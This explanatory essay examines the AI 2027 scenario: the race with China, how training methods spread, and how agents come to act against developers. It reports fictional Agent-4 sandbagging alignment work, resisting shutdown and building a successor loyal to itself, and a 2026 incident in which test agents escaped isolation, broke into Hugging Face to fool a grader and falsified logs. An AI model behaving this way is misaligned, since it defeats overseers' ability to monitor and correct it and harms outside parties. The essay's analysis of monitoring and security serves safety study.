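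The story has reached powerful people, including Vice President Vance, but it is much less clear whether it changed what they did. The United States was restricting chip exports to China, and AI companies were competing hard, well before the story was published in April 2025. Vance's government also agreed to talks with China after he read the story, so the fact that he read it doesn't support the objection any more than it weakens it.

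In a footnote to the scenario, Kokotajlo and Lifland deny trying to create a self-fulfilling prophecy and say they hope the events they describe never happen. Their story could still have effects they didn't want. The plot is a better defence, because in the race ending the United States and China both lose to AIs that neither controls, and a reader who takes this seriously has no reason to want to win such a race. The slowdown ending weakens that defence, because humanity survives after the American government shuts down its own companies' rival projects, sabotages China's and stays ahead. The authors say this is not a recommendation, but a hawkish reader could easily treat it as one.

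### A negotiated alternative

*AI 2040: Plan A* sets out the course its authors recommend. As Rodriguez and Cox describe it, the United States and China agree to ban runaway intelligence explosions and verify each other's compliance. They use the extra decade to solve alignment, spread the technology's power widely and keep the process reversible. Development would continue, but Larsen told Axios that it would take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year", with companies in several countries making slow progress. *A short summary of AI 2040* adds that research on aligning and controlling AI would continue under the treaty.

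The plan addresses the cause of the race in the model, where each team cuts its precautions because it expects the others to do so. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* explains that joint regulation would let both countries take the time they need without worrying that the other was cutting corners. Armstrong and colleagues also suggested such agreements. Their warning about information still applies if the agreement fails, since each country would then know exactly how close its rival was. But without that information, neither country could check that the other was keeping its promises.

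Antoine Buteau's *AI 2040 is a governance plan, not a forecast* describes the plan as a treaty about computing power rather than a set of voluntary promises by companies. Governments could shut down chips under inspection, which is easy to check but very expensive, or fit them with tamper-resistant devices that report what the chips are doing. Choussat and Khoja think that giving auditors comprehensive access to the major AI companies would work and be simpler.

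Secret datacentres are the obvious weakness of a treaty that relies on counting chips. *AI 2027* estimates that a country that hid 5% of its computing power could do research only about 5% as fast, so cheating would gain it little in the short run. This estimate assumes that research speed depends mainly on chips. If AI researchers can make up for a shortage of chips, as they must in the fastest takeoffs, a small hidden project becomes much more dangerous and the treaty offers less protection.

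Timing is another difficulty. *Plan A* assumes that superintelligence would otherwise arrive in 2030, but the group's November forecast puts a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. Two governments that had just agreed to report incidents to each other might then have about a year to negotiate inspections of their most valuable technology.

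## How training methods spread from leaders to followers

DeepCent has far fewer chips than OpenBrain, so it can stay close only by using what OpenBrain has already worked out. It could copy OpenBrain's weights, which are the finished model, or its training playbook, which covers the algorithms, data, training exercises, settings and order of steps used to produce a model. Stolen weights work immediately, but better models soon make them obsolete. A playbook takes chips and skilled engineers to use, but it can improve every later model its new owner trains.

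### Seven ways to catch up

| Channel | What the follower gets | What it still needs | Does it work for a model kept in-house? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published papers | A method, in as much detail as the authors chose to give | Chips, data, engineers | Only if the company publishes |
| Open weights (a model anyone may download) | A working model it can modify | Chips to run it | No |
| Distillation (training on another model's outputs) | Some of that model's abilities | A model of its own to train | Not without inside access |
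| Staff who change employer | Know-how, including what failed | Chips, data | Yes |
| Stolen secrets | Code, settings, research results | Chips, data, engineers | Yes |
| Stolen weights | The leader's exact model | Chips to run it | Yes |
| Knowing that something works | A direction worth paying for | The method itself | Only if word gets out |

Knowing that a method works is useful to a follower because most research ideas fail. A company that knows which one succeeded can put its best people on it without seeing any of the leader's code.

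*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a report from the American think tank RAND, explains that an idea is hard to protect if it is short, if many employees need it, or if outsiders can infer it from how a product behaves. Important ideas are no harder to steal than minor ones. The attention mechanism central to modern language models is simple enough to leak in an overheard phone call, whereas a complete training pipeline can run to tens of thousands of lines of code.

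They also consider a thief who got an early look at reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give the kinds of answers people prefer. The thief would not have obtained a working model, but could have made every language model it trained afterwards much more useful.

### Copying in AI 2027

Most of these channels appear in the scenario. In early 2026, a few months after OpenBrain releases Agent-0, several rival models match it, including one with open weights. OpenBrain regains its lead by releasing Agent-1. Chinese and Russian spies continually steal algorithmic secrets, but Russia has no notable AI project that could use them.

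In mid-2026 the Chinese government makes its AI companies share their discoveries, data and chips. Almost half of the country's AI computing power soon works for the group led by DeepCent, and over 80% of new chips go to a single guarded site beside a nuclear power plant. Sharing saves the companies from repeating one another's experiments, but it can't give them knowledge that none of them has. China's algorithms still fall behind because its models are worse at helping with research.

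China's intelligence agencies plan to steal OpenBrain's weights. They expect to succeed only once, because OpenBrain will notice and tighten its security. Agent-1 would speed up Chinese research by nearly 50%, but a later model would be worth more, so they wait and steal Agent-2 in February 2027.

In *AI 2027*, the thieves use an insider's credentials to get into about 25 servers and obtain the keys that protect the model. Each server sends out about 4% of the weights, roughly 100 gigabytes, slowly enough to avoid a noticeable jump in traffic. The operation takes less than two hours. A copy of Agent-1 that monitors the network detects the transfer too late to stop it. The president orders cyberattacks on DeepCent in retaliation, but they do little damage because China has disconnected its main site from outside networks.

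### How secure a company would have to be

To judge whether such a theft could succeed, the scenario uses five security levels defined in *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo et al., RAND, 2024). Each level corresponds to the strongest attacker that a company's defences would probably stop.

| Level | Attacker | People | Time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | An amateur | 1 | Days | $1,000 |
| SL2 | A professional hacker making an opportunistic attempt | 1 | Weeks | $10,000 |
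| SL3 | A crime syndicate, or a disloyal employee | 10 | Months | $1 million |
| SL4 | A leading state agency on a standard operation | 100 | A year | $10 million |
| SL5 | One of the most capable states on a top-priority operation | 1,000 | Years | $1 billion |

The figures for SL3 describe the outside attackers. A disloyal employee has much less money and expertise, but already has access.

In the scenario, OpenBrain is at SL2 in early 2026 and reaches SL3 by the middle of the year. Chinese intelligence would be at least an SL4 attacker, and RAND estimates that the most capable countries can each carry out more than 100 operations of that kind a year. With OpenBrain at SL3, a successful theft is the natural next step. It is uncertain whether a real company would still be at SL3 when it had a model worth stealing.

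Reaching the top security levels takes years. *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, an attempt to turn RAND's description of SL5 into datacentre requirements, is still in its first revision. Lifland and colleagues predicted in November 2026 that if a company trained a superhuman AI researcher (SAR) in the near future, China could probably steal the training recipe and perhaps the weights too.

They had good reason to consider the recipe the easier target. A company can keep its weights on a few guarded servers, but its researchers carry the recipe in their heads and discuss it every day. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts, who worried most about people. Employees might accidentally reveal something at a conference or over dinner, and former employees take what they know with them. The experts thought even an amateur could exploit a former employee.

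The main defence is to divide the knowledge so that few people have all of it. At the lower security levels, this mostly means ordinary good security practice. Protecting ideas from a capable state could require isolated buildings, government-style vetting, and limits on travel and remote work. These measures also slow research by keeping researchers from talking freely, which reduces the company's lead.

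### From o1 to R1

The best-documented case of a training method spreading began on 12 September 2024, when OpenAI released o1-preview, its first reasoning model. OpenAI announced that it had trained the model with large-scale reinforcement learning, and that results kept improving with more training and more thinking time. It didn't publish the method, and it showed users only a summary of the model's reasoning. The method spread without stolen weights and, as far as anyone has shown, without stolen secrets.

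DeepSeek demonstrated its own reasoning model ten weeks later, on 20 November. On 20 January 2025 it released R1, with open weights and a paper explaining how it had made the model. On a difficult American mathematics competition, DeepSeek reported scores of 79.8% for R1 and 79.2% for the full version of o1, which OpenAI had released in December.

In the paper's most striking experiment, R1-Zero, DeepSeek gave its existing base model problems with checkable answers and rewarded only correct answers and the right format. It didn't show the model any examples of good reasoning. The model's score on the mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71%, and it learned to reconsider its own steps during training.

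The algorithm has the model try each problem several times and compares every attempt with the group:

advantage = (score − group average) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose a right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and 4 of 16 attempts are right. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right attempt gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Training then makes the right attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 attempts succeed or all fail, the model learns nothing from the comparison. Older methods usually trained a second large network to estimate how well the model should be doing. Using the group average instead saves a lot of computing power.

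DeepSeek had published this algorithm in February 2024, seven months before OpenAI released o1-preview, so DeepSeek didn't need a leak from OpenAI. OpenAI's o1 showed that reinforcement learning on reasoning was worth doing at a large scale.

R1's training recipe was cheap for a company that already had the chips, the staff and a strong base model. DeepSeek later put the cost of turning its base model into R1 at $294,000. The final training run for the base model had cost about $5.6 million, excluding earlier research and failed experiments. RAND cites analysts who estimate that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware.

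Others repeated parts of the work within days. A Berkeley group spent about $30 reproducing the self-checking behaviour in a small model that played a number game. In February, another team spent about $4,500 further training a small model distilled from R1, and reported that it beat o1-preview on the mathematics competition.

Reproducing the full result was harder. When researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University applied the published algorithm to a mid-sized model, the model scored only 30% on the competition, compared with 47% for DeepSeek's own model of that size. They complained that the paper left out key details, and reached 50% in March after developing several improvements themselves. The paper made the idea available immediately, but a competent team still needed weeks to work out the missing details.

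### The distillation allegations

DeepSeek may also have had help from OpenAI's models. In January 2025, OpenAI said it had evidence that DeepSeek had trained on their outputs, which its terms of use forbid. DeepSeek's answer came in September, when Nature published a peer-reviewed version of the R1 paper. DeepSeek told the reviewers that R1 had not learned from reasoning examples written by OpenAI's models, but acknowledged that the web pages in its base model's training data included text generated by other AIs. DeepSeek addressed R1's reasoning more directly than the base model, so both companies could be telling the truth.

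In February 2026, Anthropic made a more detailed accusation, that three Chinese companies had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed about 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 13 million to MiniMax. DeepSeek had used about 800,000 examples to distil R1 into smaller models. Judging by that figure, 150,000 exchanges could improve a few skills but could hardly account for a whole model's abilities, while 13 million could make a large difference. Outsiders can't inspect the account records, and Anthropic competes with all three companies.

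Companies also commonly distill their own models. The dispute is about whether followers need permission to distill the leaders' models, and how much of the followers' progress would disappear if the leaders managed to block it.

### How far behind the followers are

Epoch AI estimates that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on the Epoch Capabilities Index. An earlier Epoch AI estimate was three months. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used a different index in June 2026 and found a lag of 3.4 months.

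The lag is longer for some skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months for cyber abilities and roughly seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, estimates four to seven months for cyber tasks.

A lag of four months means that followers have just reached a level the leader passed four months ago. They won't necessarily reach the leader's current level in another four months. The open model in yaroslavvb's comparison scored 51, the same as a closed model from March, but the best closed model by then scored 60. Epoch's average gap of 8 ECI points is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart.

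Followers may also do better on public tests than in real use. *How far behind are open models* finds that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones. Part of that difference may arise because testers pay outside companies to run open models, and those companies may run them badly. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* finds that open models took over a year to match GPT-4 on a test built from unusual machine-learning problems. R1 appeared only four months after o1-preview but did not fully catch up with it on that test.

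In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) go further and claim that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work. That is surely an exaggeration. By contrast, they think open models from mid-2026 can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic rich. If they are right about these newer models, the practical gap has narrowed even though the measured lag has not.

Catching up also takes less computing power as time passes. RAND cites an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a follower that waits four months needs only 29% less computing power than the leader used, and one with an eighth of the leader's computing power has to wait two years. But the version of R1 that DeepSeek released in May 2025 matched the ECI score of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was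 released three months earlier, and by Epoch's estimates R1 used about an eighth as much training compute.

Both scores have wide margins of error, and Anthropic may have used computing power on abilities the index doesn't measure. DeepSeek may also have been unusually efficient, or have learned from other companies' models. Whatever the reason, a shortage of chips held DeepSeek back much less than expected from the long-run trend.

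### What a lag means in a takeoff

A constant lag matters more when the leader speeds up, because the leader makes more progress in that time. If followers reach the leader's level after four months, they are behind by four months of progress at the old pace. If the leader progresses twice as fast, as METR estimates for Anthropic, they are behind by eight months of progress at the old pace. If it progresses ten times as fast, they are behind by 40 months.

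This assumes that the followers speed up as much as the leader did, but four months later. If they keep their old pace, they fall further behind every month. The table shows both cases a year after the leader speeds up, with followers starting four months behind.

| Leader's pace | Gap if the lag stays at 4 months | Gap if followers keep the old pace | Lag if followers keep the old pace |
|---|---|---|---|
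| Normal | 4 months of old-pace progress | 4 months of old-pace progress | 4 months |
| 2 times | 8 | 16 | 8 months |
| 10 times | 40 | 112 | 11 months |

The lag is likely to grow if the leader keeps its best models in-house. Followers can't download or distil a model they can't access, and they may not know what it can do. By 5 November 2026, Anthropic still hadn't released a model that had finished training in July, according to The Indian Express. Comparisons of public models don't include this delay. If followers can start copying a model only when it is released, keeping it in-house for three months extends a four-month lag to seven months.

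Having fewer chips also becomes a bigger handicap once AI does the research. Suppose labour and experiments matter equally, as in the Cobb-Douglas function described earlier. A follower with as many human researchers as the leader but half the chips does about 71% as much research (√0.5). Once AI does the researchers' work, chips provide both labour and experiments, so the follower has half as much of each and does 50% as much research. With a tenth of the chips, its output falls from 32% of the leader's to 10%.

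On the other hand, followers can skip the leader's failed experiments, and better AI makes copying faster too. An agent that can reproduce a published result overnight is especially useful to a company that is behind. Theft and hiring the leader's staff work as well for secret models as for public ones. The leader may also run into limits that slow it down, or pause after an accident, and followers would then catch up even at their old pace.

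A steady lag of four months therefore seems a reasonable guess while leaders keep releasing their best models, but a poor one for a fast takeoff. In the story, DeepCent is only two months behind when the committee meets in October 2027, and it got that close with a stolen model. With today's four-month lag, it would be where OpenBrain was in June, when the research progress multiplier was 10 instead of 50. The committee would then have twice as long to investigate Agent-4 before DeepCent caught up.

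### The case for secrecy and its cost

If a longer lead gives a company time to be careful, secrecy could make a takeoff safer. Anthropic made a version of this argument when it removed most of the key evidence from METR's assessment. It told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". In the statement that ETV Bharat published, McCandlish added that giving rivals such a roadmap would worsen the risks that worried METR, and that the information was also commercially sensitive.

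The history of R1 supports him. DeepSeek needed little more than the news that reinforcement learning had worked, and a list of the changes that had sped up Anthropic's research might be just as useful to a rival. METR found it hard even to describe some of the redactions without revealing what they protected. But Anthropic let METR publish its conclusion that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. By the same reasoning, this conclusion was already a valuable hint, because competitors now know what to look for, even though the redactions can protect the details.

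The redactions also deprived the public of a good deal of useful information. According to Zvi, Anthropic removed METR's analysis of the bottlenecks that might slow progress, which is what forecasters most need to judge whether the acceleration will last. METR also said that the redactions kept it from giving more detailed estimates of the acceleration. The safety argument for withholding those estimates is weaker, because knowing how fast a company is improving helps a competitor much less than knowing how it does so.

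Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public that month. The same redactions protect its commercial position, and outsiders can't tell which motive was behind any particular one. Secrecy gives a company time, but it also means fewer people can object if the company uses that time to speed up development.

Anthropic could show the full evidence to government officials and a few more independent reviewers who agree to keep it confidential. More people could then check METR's judgement without Anthropic publishing a roadmap, though each new reader would increase the risk of a leak.

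## How agents come to act against their developers' wishes

A longer lead gives a company more time to examine its models, but this helps only if the examination can show how the models will behave later. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain tests Agent-3 for months and still doesn't know whether it is honest. The scenario explains this failure through a series of events that starts with ordinary training and ends with Agent-4 designing a successor to serve Agent-4.

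### From written rules to Agent-4

OpenBrain has a document called the Spec, which sets out the goals, rules and principles its models should follow. Some entries are broad, such as assisting the user and obeying the law, and others cover particular words or situations. Training teaches the model to memorise the Spec and reason about it, but nobody can write the Spec directly into the weights. Training only makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Most of it is on difficult tasks, and a small part is on honesty.

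The model therefore learns from what the grader can detect. Suppose a false claim of success earns 1 point if the grader believes it and loses 9 if the grader catches it, while admitting failure earns nothing. Training favours lying whenever the grader catches fewer than one in ten false claims. A model could learn to be honest about code that a program can check and dishonest about research that takes days to verify. Agent-3 turns out roughly this way. Before its honesty training, it sometimes invents data. Afterwards it does so less often, but the researchers can't tell whether it has become more honest or better at lying.

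Training on long, independent tasks also weakens what the Spec taught. The model may loosen its definition of "honest" so that a convenient phrase no longer counts as a lie, or it may lie when honesty conflicts with being helpful. Habits that help with many tasks, such as gathering information and impressing people, may become goals in themselves. At first the model reasons each time that more information will help it serve the user. Because that reasoning uses computation, training gradually removes it and leaves only the habit.

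*AI Goals Forecast* (Kokotajlo, 2025), the scenario's supplement on this subject, gives the example of a rule to act in humanity's best interests. A model that took the rule seriously would sometimes stop to consider whether its company ought to slow down. This would leave it less time for its tasks and lower its scores, so training would favour a model that accepted the company's view of its own work.

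The model's reasoning also becomes harder to read. Agent-3 thinks in neuralese, so researchers have to ask it for a translation or use probes, detectors trained to recognise patterns inside the network that accompany bad behaviour. Agent-3 then has to monitor Agent-4, whose internal language it understands no better than people understand Agent-3's. Kokotajlo's team says that if the first AIs to automate research still reason in mostly faithful English, people will notice misalignment much more easily and the story will be more hopeful.

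By September 2027, Agent-4's goals are roughly to continue AI research, gain knowledge and influence, and avoid being shut down. Individual copies don't resist being switched off, because that happens constantly in their work, but the collective of 300,000 copies tries to preserve itself. It does most research as instructed, but holds back on the small part of alignment research that might expose it and on any research that would lead to its replacement. Researchers become suspicious when adding random noise to Agent-4 improves its performance on some alignment tasks. Noise normally makes a network worse, so the improvement suggests that Agent-4 had been deliberately underperforming. It later builds Agent-5 with the single goal of making the world safe for Agent-4.

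### The aims the team considered

Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland each estimated how likely various aims were to feature prominently in a model like Agent-3. The percentages add up to more than 100 because a model can have several aims at once.

| Possible aim | Kokotajlo | Larsen | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following the written rules | 25% | 5% | 40% |
| Doing what the developers intended, even where the rules differ | 15% | 30% | 40% |
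| Following an unintended version of either | 70% | 40% | 50% |
| Getting rewarded, or scoring well | 50% | 5% | 20% |
| Pursuing things that went along with reward in training, such as knowledge or power | 50% | 80% | 50% |
| Something else, such as a role learned from science fiction | 50% | 90% | 50% |

Three people who wrote a scenario together give estimates that differ by a factor of ten for how likely a model is to aim at reward. The argument that it would is that any other aim will sometimes earn the model less reward, and training will then adjust the model until it aims only at reward. Against this, Kokotajlo notes that people also learn through reward but rarely devote their lives to stimulating their own brains. Training is also finite, so conflicts between reward and the model's other aims may be too rare to matter. Developers could also catch a reward-seeking model by offering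 it high reward for obviously breaking the rules.

A maze experiment illustrates how a model might learn to pursue something that merely accompanied reward. Researchers trained a tiny network to find a piece of cheese, which was always near the top-right corner. When they moved the cheese elsewhere, the network went past it to the corner. Nobody watching the training could have told whether the network was aiming for the cheese or the corner. The experiment shows that the problem can occur, but it provides little evidence about which aims a large language model would learn.

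All three forecasters also gave at least an 80% chance to what the supplement calls an if-else compromise, in which a model pursues different aims in different circumstances. For example, it might ignore the Spec where it leaves room for interpretation but obey any completely explicit rule. For the plot, the team gave Agent-3 a distorted version of the Spec and Agent-4 a set of drives that had correlated with reward.

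The argument depends mostly on the change from Agent-3 to Agent-4. Agent-3 flatters people and hides its failures, but it mostly does what it is told, and a company could live with that for years. Agent-4 has aims that persist from one task to the next, that its copies share, and that conflict with OpenBrain's. Without all three properties, it would have no reason to corrupt its successor. Unreadable reasoning makes such aims harder to find but doesn't create them. AI 2027 attributes them to Agent-4's much more intense training, with new exercises and new learning algorithms, which distorts its aims further. This is plausible, but a model trained this way could also just get better at pleasing its graders.

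### Agents that exceed their instructions

People often conflate three claims: that agents exceed their instructions, that they do so in pursuit of stable aims, and that they would act together against their developer. The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 is strong evidence for the first claim and much weaker evidence for the other two.

OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit flaws in software. It hadn't applied all the safeguards it uses on the models its customers use, and it meant to keep the agents isolated from one another and from the internet. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model, and about 5% on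 the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents broke in mainly to learn how the automated grader worked, so that they could fool it. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the answer to any task in the test, but they believed the grader would also check whether they had found it in the permitted way. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have passed without the break-in, using the answers they already had.

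A milder explanation is that the test was at fault. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of the company's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. Those tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident. Many were probably impossible, since the test's designers estimate that 30–40% of the target programs can't be exploited in the intended way. Some agents could keep working for days, and nothing in the test rewarded them for giving up.

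This explains why the agents had a reason and the time to cheat, but it doesn't fully excuse them. Their instructions allowed only one kind of solution. Many agents also wrote in their reasoning that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task or unethical, but took part anyway.

The incident also supports the scenario's account of how training goes wrong. In one training exercise OpenAI describes, an agent had to recreate a piece of software. It instead obtained the original and copied it, after briefly questioning in its reasoning whether this was allowed, and received a high score. During a training run that contributed to the main model in the July incident, agents probed forbidden parts of their surroundings more and more often. The training reinforced this behaviour, and OpenAI thinks this may have made the model more likely to do the same in the July test.

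### Whether the aims last

If the agents only wanted high scores, they had no lasting aim that could turn them against OpenAI once the test was over. Most of their reasoning fits this explanation. They thought constantly about the grader, and some kept attacking Hugging Face for days because they misunderstood how the grader would score them.

Some agents risked failing their own task to gather information for the others, and this wrecked some of their runs. Others collected passwords and access that had no clear use for their own task but might help the group. An agent that cared only about its own score would have done neither. OpenAI suspects that the habit of communicating came from training in which agents worked in teams. If so, helping other agents could be an aim that, as in the maze example, went along with reward in training and carried over to a situation where nobody wanted it.

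The project also outlasted individual agents. The agent that started the main message board later handed its notes to another agent, which had the same task and more time left and went on to direct much of the work. This continuity came from the notes, so it is not evidence that the model itself carried a plan from one task to the next, as Agent-4 does.

OpenAI later built a test of how readily a model attacks computer infrastructure during this kind of exercise. The tendency could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with the standing instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT's customers get. A tendency that depends so much on the setting looks more like the if-else compromise that Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland all thought likely than like Agent-4's fixed purpose. The result is reassuring about customers' use of ChatGPT but less so about research inside AI companies, which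 regularly run their newest models internally without the full set of protections.

Nobody outside OpenAI has been able to settle the matter. The investigators couldn't run the main model themselves, and their agreement with OpenAI excluded the questions of how the behaviour arose in training and whether it was part of a wider pattern. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants investigators to be able to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations and search the training data for earlier cases. Ideally, they would also retrain models without parts of that data to see whether the behaviour goes away. If the behaviour appeared across many unrelated tasks, with no score at stake, the case for a stable aim would be much stronger.

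### Whether agents would combine against their developer

The July agents acted together. They sent over 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, divided up the work and invented rules for sharing equipment. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% quickly joined in. OpenAI quotes agents that refused, and a few took destructive steps to stop others from moving private data. But given how many joined, refusal seems to have been rare, at least among agents that had already been cooperating for hours.

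Many of the agents were copies of the same model, stuck on similar impossible tasks, and a way to fool the grader would have helped them all, so they didn't need a shared long-term aim to work together. They were also quick to accept one another's instructions. One agent stopped because its next step would have been unauthorised. Another agent, which had no authority to approve the step, posted a go-ahead with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as permission and continued. A few determined agents might therefore be able to lead a large number of hesitant ones.

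However, the agents also got in each other's way and ignored requests to pause. A collective of 300,000 agents with a single purpose, like Agent-4, would have to be much better organised.

Between 13 and 19 July, OpenAI's agents broke into the company's own systems and gained full control of a research cluster. This harmed their developer, but there is little sign that the agents saw its staff as opponents. Greenblatt (2026), in his summary of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reports that they "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans". The worst cases he and his colleagues found resembled one in which an agent proposed a harmful code change under a misleading description.

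At least a fifth of the agents in the investigators' sample showed a clear interest in falsifying the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the records contained false entries. Those entries were obvious small tests, and the agents always said they were trying to fool the automated grader. But people rely on the same records, so agents worried about human investigators could have used the same methods to hide from them.

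A common worry about safety tests is that models behave well because they recognise a test. Agent-4 does this in the story, and it can recognise OpenBrain's tests because they are shorter and simpler than its daily work. The July agents, preoccupied with the grader, also knew they were being tested, but they behaved worse because they treated the test as something to beat. A developer can therefore learn too little from a test if models behave well for it, or face a dangerous incident if they try to beat it.

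### Reading and checking the agents' reasoning

The biggest difference between the agents in July and Agent-3 and Agent-4 is that the July agents reasoned in written English. They made no effort to hide their reasoning, even while falsifying records of their actions. The investigators aren't sure why, but suggest that the agents may have learned not to worry about graders reading their reasoning, because OpenAI tries not to train on it. This restraint is valuable because models rewarded for innocent-looking reasoning could learn to produce it and cheat anyway. *AI 2027* mentions this as another route to the same ending.

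OpenAI had software that reads this reasoning and raises an alarm, but wasn't running it on these tests. The company says the current version would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is good evidence that readable reasoning helps, but the estimate is probably generous, since OpenAI used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitoring.

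Reasoning can also become hard to follow while it is still in English. Wijk and colleagues found many of the agents' messages and passages of reasoning difficult to interpret without a lot of context. The agents often seemed to understand one another immediately from messages that looked too short to make sense, perhaps because they were copies of the same model working on similar problems.

The investigators also couldn't read all of the roughly 1,300 very long transcripts in their six days on site, so they gave most of the analysis to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. These copies made mistakes that people took some time to notice, and they often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading. One described a plainly deceptive act without making clear that it was deceptive. The investigators found no case of the model lying to them,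 but weren't confident they would have noticed one.

OpenBrain's safety plan depends on this kind of delegation. The company first uses known methods to align Agent-3, then checks the result, then has Agent-3 work out how to align Agent-4. The check is inconclusive, but the company moves on to the last step anyway. Automated alignment research could still be very useful. The July investigation, for example, would have been impossible in six days without AI. But an AI assistant that shares the faults of the model it examines may overlook them, and using more copies of it won't help.

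OpenAI has since required that reasoning be monitored whenever models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools in training or tests. After the most serious alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. The company is also training its models to stop safely when a task is broken and to distrust instructions from unauthorised agents. These measures address what went wrong in July. If the bad behaviour then becomes rarer, though, OpenAI will not know whether the models have stopped misbehaving or learned to hide it, unless their reasoning stays readable enough to tell. OpenBrain faced the same question about Agent-3's invented data.

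### Harm while people still directed the research

In the story, Agent-2 is still mostly aligned in January 2027, and no model deliberately works against OpenBrain until September, when its researchers can barely follow what the AIs are doing. Real agents broke into another company in July 2026, while people still chose the research and ran the tests. *AI 2027 vs. Reality*, an online review of the scenario's first nine months, had already argued that alignment problems were arriving well before the abilities that were supposed to cause them.

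This order is better for developers in some ways. They can study bad behaviour in models that are less capable than Agent-4 and whose reasoning they can read. They can also stop for repairs, as OpenAI did, without halting a workforce of AI researchers the whole company depends on. But this order also means that a company can't wait until its research is automated to take loss of control seriously.

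The July agents were reckless, and their heavy activity crashed one of OpenAI's internal services on 4 July. Agent-4 is more patient. It never tries to escape, because OpenBrain will let it design the next model as long as it looks trustworthy. Finding many reckless agents is therefore not evidence that patient ones exist, and fixing the reckless behaviour wouldn't rule out patient agents.

Human control didn't guarantee that anyone would act on the warnings. In late May, an internal team at OpenAI saw an agent using a message board and gaining forbidden internet access. The leaders who handled the crash in July didn't know how much the agents were communicating. They had the system rebuilt, which happened to erase the messages, and restarted the tests. Within about a day, agents had set up a new message board.

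## The record so far, rival accounts, and the tests between them

OpenAI's agents caused serious trouble earlier than any model does in *AI 2027*, but most of the scenario's measurable predictions have come true late. In February 2026, Kokotajlo and Lifland graded the predictions for 2025 and estimated that AI was progressing at about 65% of the pace they had described.

### How the authors graded themselves

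The AI Futures Project divided the progress made on each quantity by the progress predicted. One example is SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real bugs in published software. The best score was 72% at the start, and *AI 2027* predicted 85% by mid-2025. The project reports that the best model reached only 74.5%. A gain of 2.5 points instead of 13 is 19% of the predicted pace.

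Revenue and valuation came closer to the forecast. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion by the end of 2025, slightly more than the $18 billion predicted, and its valuation reached $500 billion in October, four months later than predicted. The grade for time horizons depends on which prediction is used. METR's 80% horizon grew at 104% of the pace in a typical simulation that produces a superhuman coder by March 2027, but at only 66% of the pace shown on a graph the team had published, which contained an error.

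The overall result also depends on how the grades are averaged. Seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power, so Kokotajlo and Lifland averaged within each category first and then across categories, which gave 58–66%. Weighting all 15 predictions equally gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They preferred the lower figures because they were more uncertain about what computing power would achieve than about how much of it companies would have. That reason is sensible, and it is reassuring that they chose the less flattering method when grading their own work.

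The grade for uplift, meaning how much AI speeds up AI research, was only 17%. Kokotajlo and Lifland explained in comments on Steve Newman's blog Second Thoughts that this figure is easy to misread. The grade is low because they had set the starting value too high. As the AI Futures Project notes, they did so because METR's trial with open-source developers had not yet come out. As a hypothetical example, suppose they had expected the multiplier to rise from 1.2 to 1.4 and later decided that it had really risen from 1.03 to 1.23. The multiplier would have grown by 0.2, as predicted, but it would have ended only 0.03 above the old starting value, so the grade would be 15%.

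At 65% of the predicted pace, the 21 months from April 2025 to the start of 2027 become 32 months, and the 33 months to the end of 2027 become 51. The takeoff would then last from late 2027 to mid-2029. The team also expected growth in chips and staff to slow, so it moved its estimate to between mid-2028 and mid-2030. Stretching the whole timeline by one factor is convenient but hard to justify, because the early years provide little evidence about the feedback loop that determines how long the takeoff lasts.

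### The later grades

In July 2026 the AI Futures Project added a note that the pace now looked more like 75%. A fuller regrading in August gave 70–90%, depending on the metrics and the method of averaging. The AI Futures Project calculated that an automated coder (AC) would arrive in mid-2027 at a 75% pace, and Kokotajlo added that 60% would mean early 2028.

The rise from 65% does not necessarily mean that AI sped up. In August, the team dropped the computing predictions for late 2025 and the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the one for SWE-bench. That prediction had a very low grade, so removing it would raise the average even if nothing else changed. The team also began to grade public and internal uplift separately.

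The biggest error by then was in predicting public attention to AI. *AI 2027* predicted a large increase, but the survey the team had chosen to measure it showed none. The team suspects that it chose a poor measure, since AI seemed much more prominent than a year earlier. This may be right, but a forecast is hard to test if the forecaster can replace the measure after seeing the result.

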